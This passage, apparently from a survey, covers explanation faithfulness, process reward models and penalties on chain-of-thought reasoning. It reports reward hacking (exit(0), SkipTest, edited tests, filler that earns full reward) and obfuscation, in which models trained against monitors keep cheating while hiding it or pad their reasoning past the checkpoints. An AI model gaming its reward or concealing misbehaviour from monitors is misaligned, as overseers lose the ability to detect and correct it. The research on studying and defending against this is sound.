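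$$\text{LAS} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{k\in\{0,1\}} \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i:\,k_i=k}\Big(\mathbf 1[\hat y_i \mid x_i, e_i] - \mathbf 1[\hat y_i \mid x_i]\Big).$$

Each indicator is 1 if the simulator correctly predicts the model's answer from the information shown, and n_k is the number of explanations in group k.

Suppose 90 of 100 explanations leak the model's answer and ten don't, and a simulator that sees only the inputs predicts 60% of the answers in each group. With the explanations, it predicts all 90 answers in the leaking group but only five of the other ten. Overall accuracy rises from 60% to 95%, an apparent benefit of 35 points. The adjusted score is the average of the 40-point gain in the leaking group and the 10-point loss in the other, or 15 points. The explanations helped mostly by giving away the answer, and they were slightly misleading when they didn't.

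The measure shows whether an explanation helps someone predict the answer, but the explanation may not name the answer's cause. Hase and colleagues found that a method that generates explanations after the answers are chosen could reach roughly human-level scores. A hiring model that rejects women and writes a different innocent reason each time could also score well if each reason made the rejection easier to predict. To expose the bias, an auditor would have to change only the applicant's sex in the application.

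Later models learned to write explanations less by imitating annotators and more from the scores that a reward model, trained on human preferences, gave to whole responses. Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *Truthful or Fabricated?*, showed that this can make explanations less faithful. The reward model scores both the quality of the answer and the acceptability of the explanation, but it cannot check whether the explanation describes how the model reached the answer. If a forbidden cue in the prompt leads to a better answer, the highest-scoring response uses the cue and gives an acceptable reason that doesn't mention it.

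As a remedy, the researchers propose giving the reward model an estimate of which parts of the input influenced the answer, so that it can penalize explanations that conflict with the estimate. In controlled settings, this made models less likely to write misleading explanations. The method works only to the extent that the estimate is accurate and covers the influence in question, and in those settings the researchers knew in advance which cue to look for.

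## Grading reasoning steps for correctness

Mathematical solutions are easier to judge than the reasons behind a film review's verdict, because a reader can check each line of a solution, while people can disagree about which reason in a review matters most. Developers can therefore reward written reasoning for being correct instead of for resembling what an annotator wrote. They usually do this with a process reward model, a second model that scores each step of a solution. How useful these scores are to an auditor depends on what "correct" covers and on what a model learns to write once its reward depends on them.

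### From step labels to a reward

A process reward model reads a problem and the first t steps of a solution, then outputs p_t, its estimate of the probability that the latest step is correct. People label each step y_t = 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't, and training minimizes

$$-\sum_t \Big[\, y_t \log p_t + (1-y_t)\log(1-p_t) \,\Big].$$

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that each step's label records whether the step is correct, not necessarily whether the solution is on the right path. An outcome reward model can have the same design, but every step gets the label 1 if the solution's final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

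Human labeling is expensive, so some developers generate labels automatically. *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (2025) describes Math-Shepherd, a method in which a model continues the solution several times from each step, and the step's label depends on whether those continuations reach the right answer. These labels measure how likely the model is to reach the right answer from a given step, so a step containing a mistake can still get a good label if the model usually corrects that mistake later.

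To compare whole solutions, a developer combines the step scores into one number, usually their product or their minimum:

$$R_{\text{prod}} = \prod_t p_t, \qquad R_{\text{min}} = \min_t p_t.$$

The product is the probability that every step is correct, provided that each p_t is accurate and assumes the earlier steps were right. The minimum judges a solution by its weakest step. A developer can use either number to rank many solutions and pick the best, which leaves the model that wrote them unchanged. In reinforcement learning, the score changes the model. A common algorithm called GRPO has the model attempt each problem several times and computes

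$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)},$$

where r_i is the reward for attempt i. Training makes attempts more likely if they scored above the average for that problem.

### Right answers with wrong reasoning

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues compared the two kinds of supervision on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They measured how often the final answer was wrong and how often a solution with the right answer contained at least one wrong step. They chose the second measure with safety in mind, because a program can easily filter out wrong answers but not wrong reasoning behind right ones.

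In one problem, a man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and the question is how many masks he uses in two days. A model trained only on final answers correctly worked out six masks a day. It then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied by two and gave the right answer, 12.

The table shows results for a 70-billion-parameter model, which wrote 96 solutions to each problem. Human annotators checked the reasoning in 200 correctly answered problems per method.

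| Training | Choice among solutions | Wrong answers | Wrong reasoning among right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Final answers only | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human-written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Human-written solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human-written solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
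| The same, then reinforcement learning on outcome model's scores | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| The same, then reinforcement learning on process model's scores | Process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Training on final answers alone produced nearly as many right answers as training on human-written solutions, but more of those right answers had faulty reasoning. Using a reward model to choose among solutions reduced both wrong answers and faulty reasoning, and the kind of labels used to train the reward model made little difference. The paper's headline result, a fall in faulty reasoning from 14.0% to 3.4%, doesn't measure what step labels contribute. The 14.0% comes from an earlier model of a different size, which other researchers had prompted without further training, and the 3.4% comes from a model trained with rewards from an outcome reward model.

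The smallest differences in the table are within the noise. The process reward model's 3.5% becomes 0.5% if both annotators must agree that a step is wrong, and 6.5% if one is enough.

The outcome reward model did so well because it had apparently learned to check steps. Its predictions matched human step labels 85% of the time and the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognizing a bad step is easier for a model than working out the answer internally. They warn against generalizing from this result, because wrong steps in mathematics rarely lead to right answers. In other fields, bad behavior can improve the measured outcome, for example when manipulating users raises their reported satisfaction.

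*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) used harder problems, from the competition mathematics benchmark MATH, and far more labels. People labeled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions, and in most solutions they stopped at the first mistake. The researchers mainly selected solutions that had wrong answers but high scores from the current process reward model, since these revealed the model's mistakes. The finished model chose among 1,860 solutions to each of 500 held-out problems. Its choice had the right answer 78.2% of the time when it ranked solutions by the product of their step scores, and 77.6% when it ranked them by their lowest step score.

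On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, the process reward model chose a right answer for 72.9%, the outcome reward model for 63.8% and a majority vote for 61.3%. But the two reward models had learned from different solutions, and the outcome model had about ten times as many. Lightman and colleagues therefore trained smaller reward models on identical solutions, using the large process reward model to label them. The models trained on step labels did better than those trained on outcome labels at every dataset size.

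Both studies are now mainly of historical interest as measures of ability. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's paper on its first major reasoning model, reports 97.3% accuracy on the same 500 problems with one attempt at each. DeepSeek trained that model without a process reward model.

Lightman and colleagues argued that process supervision has a "negative alignment tax", meaning that the safer method also performs better. But they trained only the reward model, not the model that wrote the solutions, so they could not observe how training it on the scores would change its reasoning. They also judged the chosen solutions by their final answers. Uesato and colleagues' annotators provided the direct evidence that the written steps were more often valid.

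### Valid steps and causal steps

A step is valid if it is correct and follows from what came before. It is causal if the model's answer depends on it, so that a different step could have led to a different answer. A process reward model takes only the problem and the solution as input, so its score can't show whether a valid step is also causal. If one model works out an answer through its written steps, and another settles on the answer first and then writes the same steps to justify it, both get the same score. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the written steps need not represent the model's internal reasoning, most of which happens in its activations.

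Reasoning can also conceal a model's aim even when every step is valid. Suppose a company asks a model to find the cheapest supplier of a part, and the model has learned to favor one firm. It finds three suppliers, leaves the cheapest out of its written reasoning, compares the other two and recommends its favorite. Its arithmetic is correct, and the favorite does cost less than the one alternative mentioned. A process reward model checks only the written steps, so it would find no mistake, and neither would a monitor that penalizes stated misbehavior.

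Correct steps are more likely to have produced the answer when a model can't solve the problem without writing them out, a condition Korbak and colleagues call necessity. Suppose a model can multiply single digits internally but not two eight-digit numbers. It has to write down the intermediate products, and a mistake in one of them would normally make the total wrong. If the products and the total are all correct, this is good evidence that the total came from the products. A stronger model might multiply the same numbers internally, so the same written products would be weaker evidence.

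A solution needs only the work that the problem requires. It can include other valid steps that don't affect the answer, and it can leave out the model's reason for choosing one approach over another.

### How the scoring rule changes the steps

The rule for combining step scores can favor some ways of writing a solution over others. Suppose a process reward model gives every step a score of 0.95, and the solution's score is the product of its step scores. Five steps then score 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77, and three steps score 0.95³ ≈ 0.86. A model can therefore raise its score by presenting the same work in fewer, larger steps, which give a reader less information about how it got from one point to the next.

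This incentive arises when the process reward model scores a large step as if it were a small one. A perfectly accurate model would not create it. If two steps each have a 0.95 chance of being right, a single step that combines them has a chance of about 0.90. Merging five such steps into three would give 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.95 ≈ 0.77, the same as before. Lightman and colleagues noted that the product has a slight bias against solutions with more steps, but in their study this could affect only which solutions the reward model picked.

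Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, used several such rules in reinforcement learning and saw the format of the solutions change. One reward was

$$0.4\,\frac{k}{n} + 0.6\,y,$$

where k of the n steps are correct according to the reward model, and y is its verdict on the whole solution. This rule rewards splitting easy steps. One mistake among five steps makes k/n equal to 0.8, while the same mistake among 20 steps makes it 0.95. The model learned to split its steps, and a problem it had solved in 19 steps early in training took 39 later on, with simple additions spread over several steps. The extra steps may well have been valid, but the earlier solution shows that the model hadn't needed them.

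Another rule divided each step's reward by the number of steps. The model then put its entire solution between one pair of step markers, and the reward model usually gave it full marks after approving the opening part. A single-step solution may still contain all the reasoning, but it defeats the purpose of scoring each step.

The minimum gives no advantage to fewer steps, since three steps and five steps at 0.95 both score 0.95, but it favors avoiding any claim that could be wrong. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on problems from AIME, a difficult high-school competition, using the minimum score from a process reward model called Qwen2.5-Math-PRM. Within 100 training steps, the reward reached its maximum of 1.0 and accuracy fell to 0%. The model had learned to answer every problem with only the sentence "Alright, let's solve this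 problem step by step.", which contains no mistake.

### Reward models that respond to style

Tiwari and colleagues repeated the experiment with Skywork-o1-Open-PRM, which estimates a solution's chance of success, and used its score for the last step as the reward. The reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while the small language model's accuracy never exceeded 4%, so the reward could rise a long way without the model solving the problems. But the low accuracy alone doesn't show that this reward prevented the model from learning, because the model may have been too weak for AIME problems under any training.

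To find out why, they reworded the trained model's solutions to new problems while keeping the mathematics the same. The average score was 0.246 before training and 0.641 after it, but rewording lowered it to 0.472. The share of the gain that depended on wording was therefore

$$\frac{0.641-0.472}{0.641-0.246} \approx 43\%.$$

Tiwari and colleagues attribute the other 57% to content. The model solved few problems, so much of that content was probably elaborate but flawed reasoning.

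Testing the reward model on ordinary solutions might not have revealed this weakness. Before the training experiments, the researchers reworded existing solutions, and a larger Skywork model's scores changed by less than 0.1 in most cases. But when they removed the question and left only the solution, the average score fell by just 0.07 for the Qwen model and 0.20 for the Skywork model. Inserting a false assumption lowered the average score by 0.78 for Qwen but only 0.15 for Skywork.

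The researchers also searched for strings of text that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. A string of 100 tokens, mostly formatting and connecting words such as "Therefore" and "Thus", raised the smaller Skywork model's average score on held-out problems from 0.305 to 0.924. The Qwen model resisted this attack, but in the reinforcement learning experiment it gave full marks for a single empty sentence.

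*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) finds that these models often give high scores to plausible but incorrect steps, and traces this partly to their training data. Even a failed solution usually contains several correct steps before its first mistake. In Lightman and colleagues' dataset, only 14% of solutions reach the right answer, but 73% of the labeled steps are correct. A reward model trained on such data can learn to rate steps as correct too often.

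Rahman and colleagues found a cruder exploit with a reward model that reads the reasoning steps and then grades the solution as a whole. The language model learned to attempt the assigned problem and then append an unrelated problem it could solve. The reward model marked the appended solution as correct, so rewards reached the maximum while accuracy fell to nearly zero. A reward model that graded only the final answer failed in the same way, but only after about 400 training steps.

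The researchers stopped this by requiring exactly one answer with nothing after it. With that rule, a language model trained using a reward model that wrote out its checks before giving a verdict averaged 47.4% accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks. The same language model averaged 43.9% when its reward came from comparing its answers with the known ones. Exploitation is therefore not inevitable, at least for a 7-billion-parameter model working on mathematics. The experiment measured the accuracy of final answers, so it does not show whether the steps also became more valid.

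### DeepSeek's objections and later methods

*DeepSeek-R1* gives three reasons for not using process reward models in training. First, a single step is hard to define in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct, because automatic labels may be poor and human labeling doesn't scale. Third, a learned reward model "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining it takes more computation and complicates the process. DeepSeek still found process reward models good at ranking finished answers and guiding a search, but judged that their benefits in large-scale reinforcement learning did not justify the extra computation.

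For mathematics, code and logic, DeepSeek instead used fixed rules that checked the result and the format. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early version trained only in this way, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME 2024, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. When training R1, DeepSeek added a reward for the proportion of words in the intended language, which made the reasoning more readable but performance slightly worse. The safety reward also applied to the reasoning, while the helpfulness reward applied only to the final summary. Training therefore put some direct pressure on R1's reasoning, even though DeepSeek didn't grade the steps.

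Later results give some support to the first objection. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) reports trying many ways of dividing reasoning into steps and rewarding them, none of which helped. Even plausible rewards were specific to one task, and those for linear algebra differed substantially from those for logic. The second objection looks weaker, at least in mathematics. Rahman and colleagues had a language model check each step 16 times and took the majority verdict, which matched the researchers' own label on 89% of steps, compared with 76% for a single check.

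By November 2025, DeepSeek was rewarding reasoning again, this time by grading whole proofs. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) explain that a right answer doesn't guarantee right reasoning and that many proofs have no final answer to check. They trained a verifier to describe the flaws in a proof and give it a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. The verifier's reward was 1 − |s′ − s|, where s′ is its score and s is an expert's.

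This reward depended on the verifier's score but not on the flaws it described. The verifier could correctly give a bad proof a score of 0, invent a flaw to justify it and still earn the full reward. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second model to check whether the flaws were real and justified the score, and multiplied the verifier's reward by this model's rating. The average rating rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores remained as accurate as before. The explanations became more accurate, but this doesn't show that they caused the scores, because a verifier could still settle on a score first and then find a real flaw to cite.

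Rewarding a model for its critiques can give it new ways to exploit the reward. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a model that was rewarded for writing critiques similar to human ones. Later in training, it repeated identical critiques, which increased this reward while the reward for correct judgments fell.

In DeepSeekMath-V2, 76% of the proof-writing model's possible reward is for the proof and 24% is for accurately assessing its own work. Shao and colleagues added the second part because the model tended to call its proofs correct even when the verifier easily found errors. The finished system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

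*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a broader system in which rules or test cases check easily verified tasks. For other tasks, the model grades attempts against a written rubric, and reinforcement learning trains it to grade as well as to answer. Each reasoning mode also has its own length penalty, which affects how much reasoning the model writes. Some other systems still use process scores in training. For example, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) lists a method for search agents that adds these scores to the basic reward. *VeriGate* (2026) warns against using process reward models as the main reward, because language models can learn to exploit the reward models' systematic errors.

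Models can also learn to exploit rubrics. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a model under rubric-based training increasingly claimed that its responses met the rubric even when the requested derivation was missing, and the judge could still give these responses high scores. To measure the effect, the researchers had a judge grade the suspect responses again and quote supporting text for each criterion it marked as met. They removed credit if the quotation was missing, was only a heading, or asked for an answer without giving one. This procedure can show that a response contains a relevant passage, but the judge still has to decide whether the reasoning in it is valid.

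## Penalizing what a model writes in its reasoning

A process reward model checks reasoning for mistakes, but reasoning without mistakes can still contain something a developer wants to remove, such as a plan to cheat. The developer could penalize the model being trained whenever a monitor finds such a plan. In the best-known test of this approach, Baker and colleagues first measured how much a monitor could detect from unpenalized reasoning, then trained another model to avoid setting off a monitor.

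### What unpenalized reasoning reveals

The measurement comes from the training of what was then OpenAI's most capable reasoning model. While training on coding tasks, the model found two hacks that worked on almost all of them. Its code could call exit(0), which exploited a bug and ended the program before all the tests had run, or it could raise a SkipTest exception, which made the testing software skip the tests. Both hacks leave a recognizable string in the code, so once the researchers knew about them, they could find instances with a simple text search and check how many a monitor had caught.

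The paper compared two monitors that both used GPT-4o, a weaker OpenAI model, with the same instructions. One read the agent's reasoning and actions, and the other read only the actions and final output.

| Monitor | exit(0) hacks caught | SkipTest hacks caught | Both together | Flagged attempts that contained either hack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions only | 40% | 80% | 60% | 81% |
| Reasoning and actions | 93% | 97% | 95% | 77% |

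The last column understates how often the monitors were right, because they were looking for any kind of cheating and also flagged other hacks.

The reasoning helped because the agent often wrote down what it was doing and why. In one case it noted that a proper file reader would be hard to write, that exiting would end the tests gracefully, and that "This is unnatural but tests might pass". A monitor that reads only the code has to infer that the call to exit defeats the tests. The monitor that read the reasoning also caught hacks that worked on only one task. In one, the agent decompiled a reference solution left in the task by mistake. In another, it wrote a fake version of a data library and replaced 19 other files. The monitor detected the SkipTest hack before the human team did. After the team fixed the bugs that allowed the two widespread hacks, both quickly became rare.

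The 95% applies only to two hacks the researchers already knew about. They had come across few coding hacks that the monitor missed, but they had not searched systematically. They also found such monitors less effective against simple tricks that take little deliberation and fool a reward model, such as special formatting or a trigger phrase.

In the two misses that Baker and colleagues describe, the monitor identified what the agent had done but judged it acceptable. In one, the agent had also written some correct code, and in the other, the monitor classed the skipped tests as covering only optional features. Both are elicitation errors, in which a monitor has the evidence but misjudges it. The quality of the monitor mattered a great deal. Given the same material, the smaller GPT-4o-mini caught only 12% of instances of the two hacks, partly because it often failed to give a verdict.

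### Training against the monitor

For the training experiment, Baker and colleagues used a less advanced model and made cheating easy to measure. The agent had to repair code so that a set of tests would pass. It could edit the tests and the testing software, although it was instructed not to. A program counted an attempt as cheating if the code passed all the tests as the agent left them but failed at least one of the original tests. This misses other ways to cheat, such as writing the expected outputs into the code, but the researchers found by inspection that editing the tests was the easiest for agents to learn. The monitor read only the reasoning, so that its performance would depend on the reasoning alone.

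A control agent received reward only for passing the tests. It cheated more as training went on and wrote openly about it. By the middle of training, the monitor caught nearly all of the cheating. Its success rate rose without any improvement to the monitor, because the agent stated its intentions more plainly as cheating became common.

The second agent earned its reward only if it passed the tests and the monitor did not flag its reasoning. Throughout training, it solved more tasks honestly than the control agent. It also cheated less overall, though still often, and the share of its cheating that the monitor caught fell to near zero. In a typical example, the agent considers a few repairs, writes that it wants to double-check certain functions, and then edits a test to make it pass trivially. This is obfuscation, in which a model keeps misbehaving but its reasoning no longer reveals it.

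The second agent would look like a complete success on the metrics available in ordinary training, because it passed tests and almost never set off the monitor. The researchers could tell otherwise only because their program checked the tests. The agent cheated less, but they could no longer rely on the monitor to find the cheating that remained. The control agent is a worse model, but a developer can read what it does, find the tasks that allow cheating and repair them.

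The loss came after about the first quarter of training. Until then, the penalized agent produced more honest solutions than the control agent and cheated no more often. Baker and colleagues call this stage a strict improvement.

### Filtering answers instead of penalizing reasoning

The control agent had no help from the monitor, so directly comparing the two agents favors the penalized one. Baker and colleagues therefore also tried rejection sampling, which uses the monitor only after training. The agent attempts a task and the monitor reads its reasoning. If the monitor flags the attempt, the agent tries again, up to 32 times. The user receives the first attempt that the monitor accepts.

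With both agents filtered in this way, the penalized agent still did better early in training, solving more tasks than the control agent and cheating at the same rate. But from about a quarter of the way through training, the share of its accepted solutions that were cheats rose quickly, while the control agent's share stayed low. Filtering made almost no difference to the penalized agent because it had already learned not to trigger the monitor.

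By the middle of training, 32 attempts by the filtered control agent often failed to produce a single solution that the monitor accepted. If the monitor had an independent 90% chance of rejecting each attempt, it would reject all 32 only about 3% of the time (0.9³² ≈ 0.03), so it must have been rejecting nearly everything on these tasks. An agent that so often returns nothing is of little use, but its developer can see that something has gone wrong. The penalized agent, by contrast, always returned a solution that the monitor accepted.

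The hacks in this experiment needed little written reasoning. Editing a test takes one step, and Baker and colleagues say hacks this simple went unnoticed only because the monitor didn't see the agent's actions. Replacing a whole software library is much harder without a written plan, and an agent penalized for writing one might have to give up the hack.

They doubt that this protection will last. Models that write no reasoning are already fairly capable, and other researchers have trained models to do some of their reasoning internally instead of writing it down. Larger models also do more computation for each word they produce, so they may need fewer words for the same task. With enough training, a model might even develop a private language and use it to plan complex hacks.

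### Google's 2026 run

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) provides evidence from a small training run that was not set up to study obfuscation and was not part of any production model (quoted in Cheng, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, 2026). Dragan and Popa of Google explain in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) that a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Anthropic and OpenAI have also accidentally exposed reasoning to graders.

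During the run, solution features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common, and words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning. The share of hacks the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run after Google had stopped showing the reasoning to the grader, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. Google takes this as evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the drop in mentions.

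To see how these figures would look to someone who reads only the reasoning, suppose the 26% rise in hacking features means 26% more hacks, so that 100 hacks at the start become 126 at the end.

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| All hacks | 100 | 126 |
| Hacks the reasoning doesn't mention | 11 | 46 |
| Hacks the reasoning mentions | 89 | 80 |

A monitor that caught every mention would show a 10% decline in hacking, although total hacking had grown by a quarter and unmentioned hacking had quadrupled. This doesn't depend much on the assumption about the 26%, because with the same shares of unmentioned hacks, the number of mentioned hacks would fall unless the total had grown by more than 40%.

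A cruder monitor that counted suspicious words would have shown the 61% decline. The gap between 61% and 10% suggests that the model also wrote less about the hacks it still mentioned, or about hacks it considered and rejected. If so, a monitor that needs several sentences of evidence to flag a hack would have missed more hacks than the table implies.

The Google model still mentioned about 64% of its hacks at the end of its run, while the monitor in Baker and colleagues' experiment caught almost none. The two runs differ in too many ways to identify the reason for this gap. Baker and colleagues made the whole reward conditional on getting past the monitor and chose tasks where cheating took one step. The model's ability to control what it writes may also matter. According to Cheng, Gemini models are generally better at this than OpenAI's, which might make it easier for them to learn to leave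 something out.

Google's figures don't show that the penalty made the model hack more. The 26% figure compares the end of a run with its beginning, and Baker and colleagues' control agent also cheated more over time without any penalty. The comparison run helps explain why mentions fell, but it doesn't explain why hacking rose.

### Competing rewards

In both cases, the task reward still reinforced behavior that the penalty discouraged the model from mentioning. An agent that hacks openly can avoid the penalty if it stops hacking or stops mentioning the hack, but it is only sure to keep the task reward if it continues to hack without mentioning it.

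An invented example shows that the reward itself doesn't capture the difference. Suppose an agent attempts a task eight times, earning 1 each time it passes the tests without being flagged and 0 otherwise. The GRPO algorithm compares each attempt with the average for its task, so the attempts count as follows.

| Attempts | Passes tests | Flagged | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 honest solution | Yes | No | 1 | +1.73 |
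| 1 cheat that the reasoning doesn't mention | Yes | No | 1 | +1.73 |
| 4 cheats that the reasoning mentions | Yes | Yes | 0 | −0.58 |
| 2 honest failures | No | No | 0 | −0.58 |

The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success scores (1 − 0.25)/0.43 ≈ 1.73. Training therefore reinforces the silent cheat as strongly as the honest solution, and discourages an honest failure as strongly as an open cheat.

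Which of the two successful strategies spreads depends on how often each works. Let q be the chance that an honest attempt passes the tests, s the chance that a cheat succeeds when the agent hasn't written out a plan for it, and r the chance that the monitor catches an open cheat. If open cheats always pass the tests and the monitor flags nothing else, the expected rewards are

$$\text{honest: } q, \qquad \text{open cheat: } 1-r, \qquad \text{silent cheat: } s.$$

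With r = 0.95, an open cheat earns only 0.05 on average. Suppose the agent can solve a task honestly 30% of the time. If the cheat is a one-line edit to a test, s is close to 1, and concealing the cheat earns far more than honest work. If the cheat takes long planning and succeeds silently only 10% of the time, honest work earns more, so the same penalty makes the agent behave well.

This would also explain the early phase in which the penalty only helped. Training can't reinforce a silent cheat until the agent happens to produce one, and at first the agent usually says what it is doing. Most unflagged successes are therefore honest in this phase, so honest work becomes more common first. Silent cheats become common later, after training has rewarded the few that occurred.

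A developer can remove the conflict by fixing the tests so that cheating fails, which reduces s to zero. Penalizing the cheating itself would also work if a program could reliably detect it on every task, because cheating silently would then earn no more than cheating openly.

A reward on reasoning can be aligned with the task reward, orthogonal to it or in conflict with it, a division that Zhou and Tao (2026) credit to Kaufmann and colleagues (2026) in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*. DeepSeek's reward for keeping to one language is close to orthogonal, because a model can hack or work honestly in any language. A penalty for mentioning hacks conflicts with the task reward when hacks earn reward. Kaufmann and colleagues found that a conflicting reward can suppress discussion of the unwanted behavior while preserving the behavior itself.

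A model can satisfy such a penalty by omitting the penalized wording, but *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision* (2025) found that it can also replace the wording with substitutes that serve the same function in its reasoning. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* reports that rewards not applied directly to the reasoning can obscure it too.

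Baker and colleagues' result complicates Ought's case for process supervision, because one form of it, a penalty on reasoning, made the reasoning less informative. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend keeping some outcome supervision, so that a model can still write what it is doing. But their experiment combined the penalty with a reward for outcomes, whereas Ought proposed replacing outcome rewards with feedback on each step. Without a reward for passing the tests, training would not have encouraged the agent to edit them.

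### When pressure does less harm

Zhou and Tao tried penalizing early commitment to an answer, which should be harder to hide than a stated plan. They trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model, on short programming problems with one visible test and a few hidden ones. The usual hack was to write the visible test's expected answer directly into the code. They penalized early commitment because a model can decide on this hack at once.

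To measure commitment, the researchers cut the reasoning off partway, had a frozen copy of the model write four answers from the partial text, and counted how many matched the model's final answer. One version of the penalty used a single cut after 25% of the reasoning, and another averaged over five cuts from 10% to 90%. A third measure used a probe that read the model's internal activations. Before using these measures in training, they checked them on 256 finished attempts, half of them hacks. All three separated hacks from honest work moderately well, with AUCs of 0.73 to 0.78.

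The table shows the results of training against each measure three times, changing only the random seed. An attempt counts as a hack if it passes the visible test but fails at least one hidden test.

| Penalty | Penalized score at the end | Share of attempts that were hacks |
|---|---|---|
| None (one run) | | 98.4% |
| Commitment, five cuts | Median of 0 in every run | 15.6%, 88.3%, 93.8% |
| Commitment, one cut | Median of 0 in every run | 9.4%, 13.3%, 93.0% |
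| Probe on activations | Near 0 in every run | 95.3%, 96.1%, 96.9% |

The score did not indicate how much the model hacked. In the runs that ended with heavy hacking, the model had learned to begin with general planning and filler, which pushed the hardcoded answer past the point where the measurement cut the text. In the single-cut version, the run that hacked most had a lower average score than the two that hacked least.

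The probe failed for a different reason. Zhou and Tao had checked it at the end of the model's code, but in training it was applied after an added exchange asking whether the model had responded truthfully. There, the score was almost zero from the first recorded step, so it put hardly any pressure on the model. A developer who looked only at the score would have mistaken this error for success.

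Three of the six runs with a commitment penalty turned out much better than the run without one. In those three, 9% to 16% of attempts were hacks and 31% to 42% passed every test, while none passed every test in the unpenalized run. Zhou and Tao don't regard these runs as under control, because the models still hacked and might have hacked more with longer training. One of the other penalized runs looked similar until step 96 of 120, then switched to hacking.

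The training settings also matter. All of these runs used only a weak penalty for moving away from the starting model. Zhou and Tao took their environment from Taufeeque and colleagues (2026), who trained models against activation probes under many combinations of settings. In that earlier study, hacking and evasion were common when the penalty for moving away was weak, and honest behavior appeared when both that penalty and the penalty for being caught were high enough. This is plausibly because a model kept close to its starting point has less room to develop a way of hacking that the detector misses.

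Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, report some of the most encouraging results. The paper's conference version describes three settings in which a small model, Qwen3-4B, learned to hack by overwriting its tests in coding, flattering the user in medical chat, or making up facts in short biographies. In the coding setting, models sometimes learned to evade even highly accurate monitors by exploiting systematic flaws in them. Monitors whose penalties revealed more information suppressed hacking better, but models evaded them more often, so a penalty can evidently also teach a model what the monitor misses.

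Wong and colleagues used these lessons to design monitors for the other two settings, and some of their interventions reduced hacking to its level before training. If that holds, the models have little hacking left to conceal. Including easier problems in training could also reduce hacking, which fits the comparison of q and s, because an agent that can often solve a task honestly gains less from cheating. These results show how often the models hacked, but they don't establish what an auditor needs to know, which is whether written reasoning would still expose the remaining hacks.

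A developer can also reward reasoning that carries information about the output, as Anwar and colleagues did. Earlier training had made the reasoning of three models less informative, and this method restored most or all of the lost monitorability. It also made unsafe behavior easier to predict in models that had not lost monitorability.

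## Training pressure that reaches the reasoning indirectly

A developer who stops grading a model's reasoning still has to train its outputs. That training can change the reasoning too, even though the grader never reads it. A language model usually writes its reasoning and its output as one continuous text, using the same weights for both, and reinforcement learning adjusts the whole text according to the reward.

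### How a reward on the output changes the reasoning

Let x be the prompt, z the reasoning, o the output, and π_θ(z, o | x) the probability that a model with weights θ writes that reasoning followed by that output. A grader reads only the output and gives it a reward R(o). The expected reward is the sum of π_θ(z, o | x) R(o) over every possible z and o. Training moves the weights along the gradient of this sum, the direction in which it rises fastest. Because ∇π = π ∇log π, the gradient is

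$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[R(o)] \;=\; \mathbb{E}\big[R(o)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z,o \mid x)\big].$$

The model writes the reasoning first, so π_θ(z, o | x) = π_θ(z | x) π_θ(o | x, z). The logarithm turns this product into a sum, which splits the gradient into two terms:

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[R(o)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z \mid x)\big]}_{\text{reasoning term}} \;+\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[R(o)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o \mid x,z)\big]}_{\text{output term}}.$$

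The reasoning term reinforces whatever reasoning tends to come before rewarded outputs. If r(z) is the average reward of the outputs that follow reasoning z, this term equals E[r(z) ∇log π_θ(z | x)]. A developer would get the same expected update by giving the reasoning itself the score r(z).

When the reward depends only on whether the answer is correct, r(z) is the chance that the reasoning leads to a correct answer, and the training pressure favors useful reasoning. But developers also train outputs to follow usage policies and to please people. Suppose the reward is T − P, where T is 1 if the answer is correct and P is 1 if the output mentions something the developer doesn't want to see.

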